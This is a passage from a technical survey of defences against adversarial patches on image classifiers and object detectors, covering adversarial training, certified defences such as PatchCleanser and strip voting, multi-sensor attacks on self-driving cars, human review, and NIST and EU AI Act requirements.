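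The gains varied more between attacks on other detectors. On FCOS, which finds and labels objects in one stage, PBCAT raised AP from zero to 0.55 on AdvTexture but only from 0.54 to 0.58 on Thys's patch. Training on faint changes alone lowered AP on Thys's patch to 0.30. DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, reached 0.57 on AdvCaT but only 0.17 on AdvTexture.

Patterns made for an undefended model were much less effective against the PBCAT version of Faster R-CNN. It scored an AP of 0.91 against one kind of patch computed on an ordinary Faster R-CNN and 0.86 against another. Li and colleagues also ran it on four videos of people wearing the two printed garments and say it detected the people in most frames, though the garments were designed to fool an undefended detector.

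A filter can help a lot when a detector is trained with less compute. A Faster R-CNN trained only on faint changes, with the wavelet filter by Zhang and colleagues in front of it, beat PBCAT by about 0.10 on a square patch and on AdvTexture, and roughly matched it on AdvCaT. The two papers report nearly identical scores for that detector without the filter, so the comparison is probably fair. Combining the filter with a PBCAT detector might work even better.

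### An attacker who keeps trying

Rao's group found that testing with a short attack can make a trained model look much safer than it is. They attacked the photograph classifier trained on randomly placed patches. The attack caused errors on 16.7% of images with 25 steps per patch, the number used in training, and on 57.2% with 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues kept the original settings of the patch and garment attacks, so longer attacks might lower PBCAT's scores too.

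PBCAT's results also depend heavily on its settings. Keeping 70% of the small squares instead of 50% cut AP on AdvTexture from 0.60 to 0.19. If the researchers chose the settings based on scores against these same attacks, PBCAT will probably do worse on an attack it wasn't tuned for.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, computed patches against YOLOv10, retrained the detector on them, and repeated the process for several rounds, each time computing new patches against the retrained detector. Only a quarter of the people in the training images carried a patch, because a detector trained on too many may start to treat the patch as part of a person and report people who aren't there. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, with an AP of 0.58 or 0.59 on COCO's stricter measure.

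The retrained detectors resisted old patches better, but new ones still did some harm. When the researchers trained only on the latest three patches, each detector became worse at resisting the patches from the round before. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training images solved that problem.

Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough, but their experiment is a rather weak test of the method. Each patch took about three and a half hours to compute, so even the last detector trained on at most 15 fixed patches, while PBCAT changes its patches at every update. *IPG* (2025) reports that training on its generated patches made a model more robust to those patches and to ordinary obstructions, but resisting patches from the training set is easier than resisting new ones.

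A better inner loop would still provide no guarantee, because it finds a damaging patch but not necessarily the worst one. Even Rao's small colour patches, at 8 by 8 pixels, have 192 values, each with 256 possible levels. That makes about 10⁴⁶² patterns for every position in the image, far too many to try.

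## Can resistance to a patch be proved?

Resistance can be proved for some images and for patches up to a set size. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within that size can change its answer, whatever the pattern and wherever in the image the attacker puts it. Nobody has to test all 10⁴⁶² patterns, because the proof doesn't depend on what the patch contains. It is based only on which parts of the image a patch could touch, and it holds even if the attacker fully controls whatever the model computes from those parts.

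Let D be a defended classifier, x an image with correct label y, and A(x) the set of all versions of x that differ from it only inside one patch. A certificate for x states that

$$D(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x)$$

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model provably classifies correctly whatever single patch of a given size is added. If it is 62%, no attacker using one such patch can push accuracy on the test images below 62%, even with full knowledge of the defence. This rules out what happened to LGS, which looked strong until someone tried a better attack. Real accuracy under attack is usually higher than certified accuracy, because the model may still classify an image correctly under every patch when this can't be proved.

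### Tracking every possible value

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues broke LGS and, in the same paper, published the first certified defence against patches. The defence uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with the range of values it could take under attack. The five-pixel patch on the toy classifier can lower the score by at most 0.25, so a score of 0.30 can't fall below 0.05 and the answer "sign" is safe. A score of 0.15 could fall below zero, so it gets no certificate.

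In a deep network the ranges widen from layer to layer, because the method bounds each number separately even when the numbers can't all reach their extremes together. Wide ranges prove nothing, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow. Chiang's group tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that the best model took 15.4 hours to train on one graphics card. The model labelled only 47.8% of unpatched photographs correctly, and had certificates for 30.3% against a 5-by-5-pixel patch. Chiang and colleagues thought the method unlikely to work on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) lists the amount of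 computation needed for training and the restriction to small images as the method's main weaknesses.

### Voting over strips

Levine and Feizi replaced the ranges with a vote. Their program blanks out all but one vertical strip of the image and uses a network to label the object from what remains. It repeats this for a strip starting at every column, wrapping round at the edge, and returns the label with the most votes. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 columns, so it gets 32 votes.

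A patch can change the vote of a strip only if the two overlap. Suppose each strip is 4 pixels wide and a patch covers columns 10 to 14. A strip overlaps the patch if it starts anywhere from column 7 to column 14, which makes eight strips. In general, a patch p pixels wide touches p + s − 1 strips of width s. At worst, each of those strips switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If n₁ and n₂ are their votes, the leader is therefore safe whenever

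$$n_1 - n_2 > 2(p + s - 1)$$

With p = 5 and s = 4, the lead has to be more than 16.

| Vote without a patch | Lead | Worst case with a patch | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 7 | 18 | 17 to 15 | yes |
| 24 to 8 | 16 | 16 to 16 | only if the leader wins ties |
| 23 to 9 | 14 | 15 to 17 | no |

The program breaks ties in favour of the label listed first. The network may abstain on a strip or vote for several labels, but the argument still holds because each strip can remove at most one vote from the leader and add at most one to the runner-up.

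The proof depends only on how many columns the patch covers, so it also holds for a patch 5 pixels wide that runs from the top of the image to the bottom. A patch 14 pixels wide, however, touches 17 of the 32 strips, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote.

On CIFAR-10, strip voting certified 57.6% of photographs against the 5-by-5 patch and labelled 83.8% of unpatched ones correctly, a large improvement over Chiang's method. On ImageNet, with a 42-by-42-pixel patch, it certified only 13.9% and labelled only 44.6% of unpatched photographs correctly. A narrow strip is often enough to distinguish between CIFAR-10's 10 classes, but not between ImageNet's 1,000.

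Vision transformers later made strip voting much more accurate. In the ImageNet figures collected in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a 2022 version called ViP certified 41.4% of images against a 32-by-32 patch. It labelled 70.8% of unpatched images correctly, still well short of the 84.8% that an ordinary vision transformer can reach.

### Two rounds of masks

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, kept nearly all of that accuracy by covering a small part of the image instead of most of it. Their defence works with any classifier, and needs a set of square masks large enough and close enough together that every possible patch fits entirely under at least one. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks in each direction, the spacing s and the mask width m are

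$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with a 32-pixel patch and a 6-by-6 set of masks gives a spacing of 33 and masks 64 pixels wide, each covering about 8% of the image. The program then works as follows:

1. Classify the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
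2. Otherwise, note the most common label and take each mask that gave a different one.
3. Keep that mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all the resulting labels match the label from the first mask alone, return it.
4. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a patch makes a stop sign look like a speed-limit sign. With one mask at a time, the classifier might label the image "speed limit" 33 times, "yield" twice and "stop" once. The program then adds second masks, one at a time, to each of the two images labelled "yield", and the labels disagree. When it does the same to the image labelled "stop", the label stays "stop" every time. The program therefore returns "stop", even though the other 35 masks gave a label other than "stop" in the first round.

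To certify an image, the researchers check that the classifier labels the patch-free image correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 630 pairs, which makes 666 checks. If the label is correct in all of them, no patch can make the program return a wrong label.

The proof uses a mask M that covers the whole patch. With M applied, the patched and clean images are identical, so the classifier must give the correct label, with or without a second mask. The 36 labels in step 1 therefore can't all be wrong. A wrong label can't pass step 3 either, because M is one of the second masks and yields the correct label. If the most common label is wrong, M is among the masks tested in step 3, where its label stays correct under every second mask, so the program returns the correct label before step 4.

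The table gives ImageNet results for one square patch covering 2% of the image, all from Xiang's paper. PatchGuard, an earlier defence from the same research group, uses a network in which each feature depends on only a small area of the image.

| Defence | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
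| PatchCleanser, fewer masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is higher than the ordinary accuracy of the two older methods. It is higher still on easier tasks, reaching 96.4% on a ten-class version of ImageNet with the same patch size. But PatchCleanser takes 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car travelling at 30 mph covers 9 metres. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defence on only some frames of a video, or on several graphics cards at once.

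### When a mask hides the sign

Double masking works only if the classifier can still recognise the object with two pieces missing. Road signs are a hard case because a small symbol in the middle often determines the meaning. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the defence certified only 4.8% of signs. With a smaller network, the error rate was about 3% for masks near the border but 50% to 59% for each of the four central masks, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

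The researchers then trained the classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the ResNet-50, while accuracy on unpatched signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The proof still holds because it doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained.

The gain over PatchCleanser as published is probably smaller than it looks, because Xiang's group had already trained their classifiers on images with random squares blanked out, while Saxena's ordinary networks had no such training. Training can also help only so much with speed limit signs, because if two masks cover all the digits, no classifier can distinguish a 30 from an 80.

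Saxena and colleagues also attacked the signs with computed digital patches. The ResNet-50 trained on masks labelled 85.7% of the attacked signs correctly with the defence and 80.7% without it. The patches targeted only the classifier, so an adaptive attack might do more damage. But the certificates mean that no attack with one such patch could bring accuracy on these 2,000 test images below 60.0%.

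### Accuracy, proof and speed

PatchGuard is fast because it runs the network only once. A patch can corrupt only the features whose receptive fields overlap it, and in each direction their number is at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{t} \right\rceil$$

where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field and t the distance between neighbouring fields. With a patch and a field both 32 pixels wide, and fields 16 pixels apart, the patch can corrupt 4 by 4 features out of 14 by 14, or about 8%. The small fields also cost accuracy, as they did in Saha's experiment with YOLOv2.

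Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, combined this idea with double masking. They split a network at a chosen layer, so that the first part has a small receptive field and runs only once. The program then masks the resulting features instead of the image, and runs only the rest of the network for each mask. Splitting near the end is fast because little has to be repeated. The operator can choose any earlier layer, back to the very beginning, where the method is the same as PatchCleanser.

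The fastest versions of PatchCURE run about as quickly as an undefended model, and Xiang and colleagues report certified accuracy more than 18 percentage points above that of earlier fast defences. In a test by Zhou's group on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch, one version certified 53.4% of images and correctly labelled 81.4% of unpatched ones. PatchCURE therefore lets a defender avoid most of PatchCleanser's delay, but it certifies fewer images.

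Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim to avoid this trade-off with *CertMask*, a newer method that uses one round of masks instead of two. They report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet with a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. The masks overlap so that at least six cover any possible patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the program returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one.

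The theorems in the paper prove that enough masks cover the patch, but not that the vote then picks the right label. It can pick the wrong one if, for example, the six covering masks all give "stop" and a seventh mask that covers most of the patch does too. "Stop" then appears seven times instead of six, so the program returns the most common label, which the attacker may control. Being right under every single mask is enough to prove the weaker guarantee that a defence will detect a patch. For a defence that only raises an alarm, Xiang's group measured up to 74.3% on the same task, close to CertMask's figure.

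The claim about speed is also doubtful. The paper's own formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for sixfold cover of a 32-pixel patch with masks 48 pixels wide, whereas PatchCleanser needs at most 666 runs of the classifier. Until someone proves that the voting rule works, 75.5% shouldn't count as certified accuracy in the same sense as the other figures.

### Certifying an image that may already have a patch

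Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images with known labels. An operator's camera image has no known label and may already contain a patch. PatchCleanser could instead compare the classifier's labels for the masked images with its label for the unmasked image. But if a patch has fooled the classifier, covering the patch with a mask changes the label, so PatchCleanser can't issue a certificate. It may well return the correct label, but the operator can't tell from the output that the label is safe.

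MRCert, published in 2026, can prove for some patched images that its label is the one it would have given without the patch. If it detects what seems to be a patch, it looks for a first mask under which adding any three more never changes the label. If it finds one, no further patch can change the output. This guarantee also covers the clean original, because that differs from the camera's image only inside the existing patch.

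Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. Among the attacked images that the unprotected classifier got wrong, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%, and PatchCURE did so for none. With a 32-pixel patch, the figure for MRCert was 24.8%. MRCert certified fewer clean images than PatchCURE did, 39.5% compared with 53.4% for the larger patch. Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

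A certificate of this kind doesn't mean the label is correct. If the defence mistakes an unpatched photo of a wolf for a husky, it can still certify "husky".

### What a detector can guarantee

Detectors are harder to certify, because a patch could remove, move or relabel any of their boxes, or add new ones. DetectorGuard (2021) and ObjectSeeker (2023) give guarantees only against hiding attacks, and each guarantee covers a single object.

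DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second model, adapted from a certified classifier, that marks areas where an object seems to be. If the second model marks an area where the detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. If an object has a certificate, DetectorGuard is guaranteed to detect it or raise an alarm. An attacker can therefore still make the box disappear, and can also set off alarms on purpose. Xiang's group made the same complaint about alarm-only defences for classifiers, since a driverless car has nobody to hand the decision to.

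ObjectSeeker masks parts of the image instead of relying on alarms. It draws a line across the image, blacks out everything on one side, and runs the detector on the rest. It repeats this for both sides of many horizontal and vertical lines, and adds the boxes it finds to those from the full image. A patch that lies entirely in the blacked-out part can't affect what the detector finds in the rest, whatever its size or shape. An object gets a certificate if, for every possible patch position, the detector finds the object in at least one image where the patch is completely blacked out.

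This still guarantees much less than a classifier's certificate. The line may cut through the object, so the guaranteed box may contain only half a car. The patch also remains visible in many of the other images, where it can produce false boxes that the program may keep. ObjectSeeker could therefore certify that a car will detect a pedestrian, but it can't rule out the car braking for one who isn't there.

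### Bigger patches, more patches and whole surfaces

All the certificates for classifiers hold only up to a maximum patch size, which an attacker can exceed. A 10-inch square on a stop sign 30 inches wide covers about 11% of a close crop, more than four times the share in Saxena's test. PatchCleanser can use larger masks, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the image and 20.5% for one covering a quarter. Overestimating the patch size means fewer images can be certified but hardly affects ordinary accuracy, so it is safer than underestimating, which voids the proof. Blur and image compression can also spread a sticker's effect slightly beyond its edges, so a careful operator would allow for a patch somewhat larger than the sticker.

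The share of images that can be certified also depends on the patch's shape. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% of them against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% against all rectangular patches of up to that area, including a line across the picture.

Most of these methods also assume a single patch, although Eykholt's stop sign carried several separate stickers. Against two patches, PatchCleanser has to classify the image correctly under every set of up to four masks. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 combinations, compared with 666 for one patch. In the same test, it certified 45.8% of images against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. Zhou's group found that neither PatchCURE nor a recent strip-voting method could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, which together cover 9% of the picture.

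None of these proofs helps against a pattern that covers a whole jacket or car. A mask large enough to hide the pattern would also hide the object, and every strip that shows the object would show the pattern. Levine and Feizi acknowledge that strip voting also doesn't protect against faint changes to the whole image, because these affect every strip. For adversarial clothing, the defences with the best evidence, such as PBCAT and the wavelet filter combined with adversarial training, still have no proof of resistance.

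## What protects a deployed system besides the recognition model?

A car or a security system can check the recognition model's output before acting on it. Other software can compare that output with earlier frames, a second sensor or a stored map, and a person can confirm the decision. These checks matter most against patterned clothes and painted vehicles, for which no certified defence exists.

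### Many frames instead of one

A tracker is a program that links the boxes around one object from frame to frame. It may wait for several detections before it reports a new object, so that a single stray box has no effect. Suppose a detector reports an object in a share q of the frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least k detections in n frames would be

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

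The table shows this chance for ten frames, about a third of a second of video.

| Detections the tracker requires | Object reported in 50% of frames | Object reported in 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 7% |
| 6 of 10 | 38% | 0.01% |

If a jacket hides a pedestrian in 90% of frames, the last column applies, and the tracker will probably miss them unless it accepts a single detection. But the same column also describes a false stop sign that appears in 10% of frames, and here the strict rule is the better one. No setting is best against both hiding and appearing attacks. (Cars that store a sign as soon as they detect it are close to the first row.)

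The majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2017 would correct an occasional misreading. It would not have helped against the ShapeShifter signs, which Faster R-CNN almost never recognised.

Real video frames aren't independent. A pattern might hide an object in every frame until the car is 10 metres away and then fail in every frame. The tracker would find the object, but perhaps too late for the car to brake.

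Attackers can also target the tracker, which estimates where each object is heading. A few misplaced bounding boxes could make those estimates wrong even after the detector recovers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, cites a 2020 paper on attacking multiple-object tracking and a 2022 paper on physically hijacking trackers.

### A second kind of sensor

Lidar fires laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar measures distance and speed and works in darkness and fog. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that a sticker changes an object's colours but not its shape, so it barely affects the lidar points. A person in an adversarial jacket should therefore still look like a person in the lidar data. Thermal cameras may likewise not register ordinary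 paint and print.

Lidar helps much less with a misread speed-limit sign, because it measures the sign's shape far better than it detects the digits.

The benefit of a second sensor also depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose a pattern hides a pedestrian from the camera in 90% of cases, the lidar misses 5% of pedestrians whatever they wear, and these errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, it misses 4.5% of pedestrians. If it brakes only when both do, it misses 90.5%. But under the first rule, the car also brakes whenever a sticker makes the camera detect a pedestrian who isn't there.

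### One cone that fooled both

The 4.5% figure depends on the two sensors failing separately. Cao and colleagues set out to make them fail together by changing an object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the lidar points. They had full access to the detectors. Their program works as follows:

1. Start with a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone.
2. Render it into a street photograph and the matching lidar data, as it would look from a range of positions.
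3. Run the camera and lidar detectors and measure how strongly each detects the object.
4. Move the points of its surface slightly to lower both scores, by no more than 2 cm along each axis, and return to step 2.
5. Print the result on a 3D printer.

The lidar half was harder. Lidar detectors usually sort points into small cells and summarise each cell. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a tiny movement usually changes nothing and gives the program no gradient to follow. Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a smooth approximation, in which a point near the edge counts partly towards the cell.

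The attack targeted detectors from Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, and also YOLOv3 as a camera model. It counted as a success only if both sensors missed the object, so the result doesn't depend on the rule for combining their outputs. The table shows the results for the traffic cone.

| Test | Ordinary cone | Altered cone |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered into 100 real street scenes, 7 metres ahead | detected in all 100 | missed by both sensors in all 100 |
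| Printed at 1:6.67 scale, with a real camera and lidar | detected at 19 of 20 positions | missed by both sensors at 18 of 20 |
| Simulated drives at 30 km/h | no collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

In the simulated drives, neither sensor detected the cone in any frame, so a tracker would have had nothing to track. A toy car was slightly harder to hide, and the attack succeeded 91% to 97% of the time. Toy cars made for one pair of detectors fooled other pairs about 75% of the time.

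In the same study, Cao and colleagues also dented the cone at random, moving its surface points by about as much as the computed shape did. The camera, the lidar or both still detected this cone in 92 of 100 scenes. This suggests that a pair of sensors can cope with ordinary damage, but Cao and colleagues report no camera-only figure for the dented cone, so it isn't clear how much the lidar contributed.

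The experiments are strong evidence that a second sensor does not guarantee protection against an attacker who knows both models. They are weaker evidence about real traffic, because nobody drove a full-sized car with both sensors towards the printed cone. The small-scale test covered only positions equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres away, where the detectors found the ordinary cone most reliably. The only full-scale road test used lidar alone and a 75 cm cube. The detector found an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in 1 of 108.

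The attack also takes more effort than applying a sticker. The attacker needs an industrial 3D printer to make a metre-high cone, and then has to leave the cone in the road.

Simple defences helped only partly. Smoothing the inputs cut the attack's success rate against the Apollo detectors to 66% without affecting detection of the ordinary cone, and retraining YOLOv3 on altered benches cut the success rate for benches to 69%. Cao and colleagues didn't test either defence against an adaptive attack. They suggested adding radar, or more cameras and lidars mounted in different places, but left testing these additions to later work.

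### When the fused model relies on the camera

Apollo runs a detector for each sensor and combines their results using fixed rules. Other systems merge the sensor data inside a neural network, which learns from its training data how much to rely on each sensor. To attack such a system, it may be enough to fool the sensor that the network relies on most.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine camera and radar data, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distance. They used recorded drives from nuScenes, a public dataset, and altered the data from one sensor at a time. The eight camera attacks were seven kinds of blur and an extra lens that distorts the picture. Three other attacks altered the radar points.

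Even moderate camera attacks severely reduced performance, although the radar data was intact. The radar attacks had little effect on object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' design. A camera image gives information about every part of the scene, whereas radar returns only scattered points, which the models filter and often give little weight.

The size of the gap partly depends on the attacks, since there is no common scale for comparing the strength of a blur with that of a radar disturbance. None of the attacks was a patch. A patch might do less damage than blur because it leaves most of the picture intact, but it might also be harder to notice. Zhou's group recommends that a system estimate how reliable each sensor is at any moment and rely less on a bad one. A program could easily detect blur, but it may judge a sharp picture with a patch in it to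 be perfectly reliable.

### What a map can correct

A stored map helps a car check objects that stay in one place, such as road signs. If the map gives a limit of 35 mph and the camera reads the sign as 85, as it did in McAfee's test, the car can keep to the lower figure. The map also still shows a stop sign when stickers prevent the camera from recognizing it.

If the car always chose the lower limit, an attacker could slow motorway traffic with a false 20 mph sign. The car can't just ignore signs that aren't on the map, because roadworks bring temporary limits and maps go out of date. A map built from passing cars' reports could also record the wrong limit if enough cars misread an altered sign. Maps also can't show a pedestrian in a patterned jacket or a cone placed in the road that morning.

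### A person who confirms the decision

Most adversarial patterns don't fool people, so a person who looks at the image can correct many of the model's errors. Human review works well against appearing and misclassification attacks. If a patch makes a detector report an intruder, a guard who checks the image can see that the yard is empty.

Human review works badly against hiding attacks when the reviewer sees only what the model has flagged. Suppose a system flags 200 of 10,000 video clips and a guard watches those 200. Someone whose jumper hid them from the detector is in one of the other 9,800, which nobody watches. If the guard also checked 98 of those at random, the chance of finding that clip would be 1%. Drone operators may have the same problem. They would easily recognise a striped truck on the screen, but if software searches the video for them, they may never look at that part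 of it.

Frequent false alarms weaken this check further. When fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, as in the earlier patch finder example, a guard may start to dismiss alarms without looking properly.

A driver who is watching the road can still brake for a cone that the car has missed, but has little time to do so, because a car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres every second. Cao and colleagues surveyed 105 people, who generally found the team's altered cone no more suspicious than an ordinary one, but a driver only needs to see the cone, not notice the tampering. A self-driving car doesn't have this protection if its passenger isn't watching the road.

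### What official texts ask for

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, its guide to these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Adversarial patches belong under evasion, which the guide lists among violations of a system's integrity. It has a separate entry for black-box evasion and also discusses transfer, real-world attacks and mitigations. Attacks that slow a detector down with false boxes would probably come under "energy-latency" attacks on availability.

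The introduction is less careful than the evidence warrants. It mentions vehicles swerving into oncoming lanes, misread stop signs, and people in glasses misidentified "in high-security settings". If these are the well-known experiments described earlier, all three relied on special access or on test conditions that favoured the attacker.

The guide is voluntary and creates no legal duty. It gives organisations a vocabulary and a list of mitigations, but Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use.

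Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Adversarial patches are such inputs. The measures may prevent, detect or respond to attacks, so checks outside the model may also count. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2023) thought that a system could comply with the draft law through measures beyond the model, but warned that this might not be feasible for some high-risk systems.

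In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

| High-risk systems | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

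Annex III includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Regulation names biometric systems for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. A detector that only draws boxes around people does none of these. A camera that uses one may therefore fall outside the biometric category, even if an adversarial jumper can fool it, but another listed use might still cover it.

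Annex I products include medical devices, as the National Law Review notes. Cars are in a separate part, Section B, to which Article 15 doesn't apply directly. The EU plans to put corresponding requirements into the laws for those products instead. The Regulation also moved machinery to Section B, with equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028.

If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, such as face recognition for the police, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

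Neither NIST's guide nor Article 15's wording on attacks sets a test that a camera system must pass against patches. Neither specifies a patch size, a viewing distance, a maximum attack success rate or whether the attacker in a test should know the defence. These choices can decide the result, as they did for LGS. Technical standards could supply these details, but the European Union cited their late arrival as one reason for postponing the duties.
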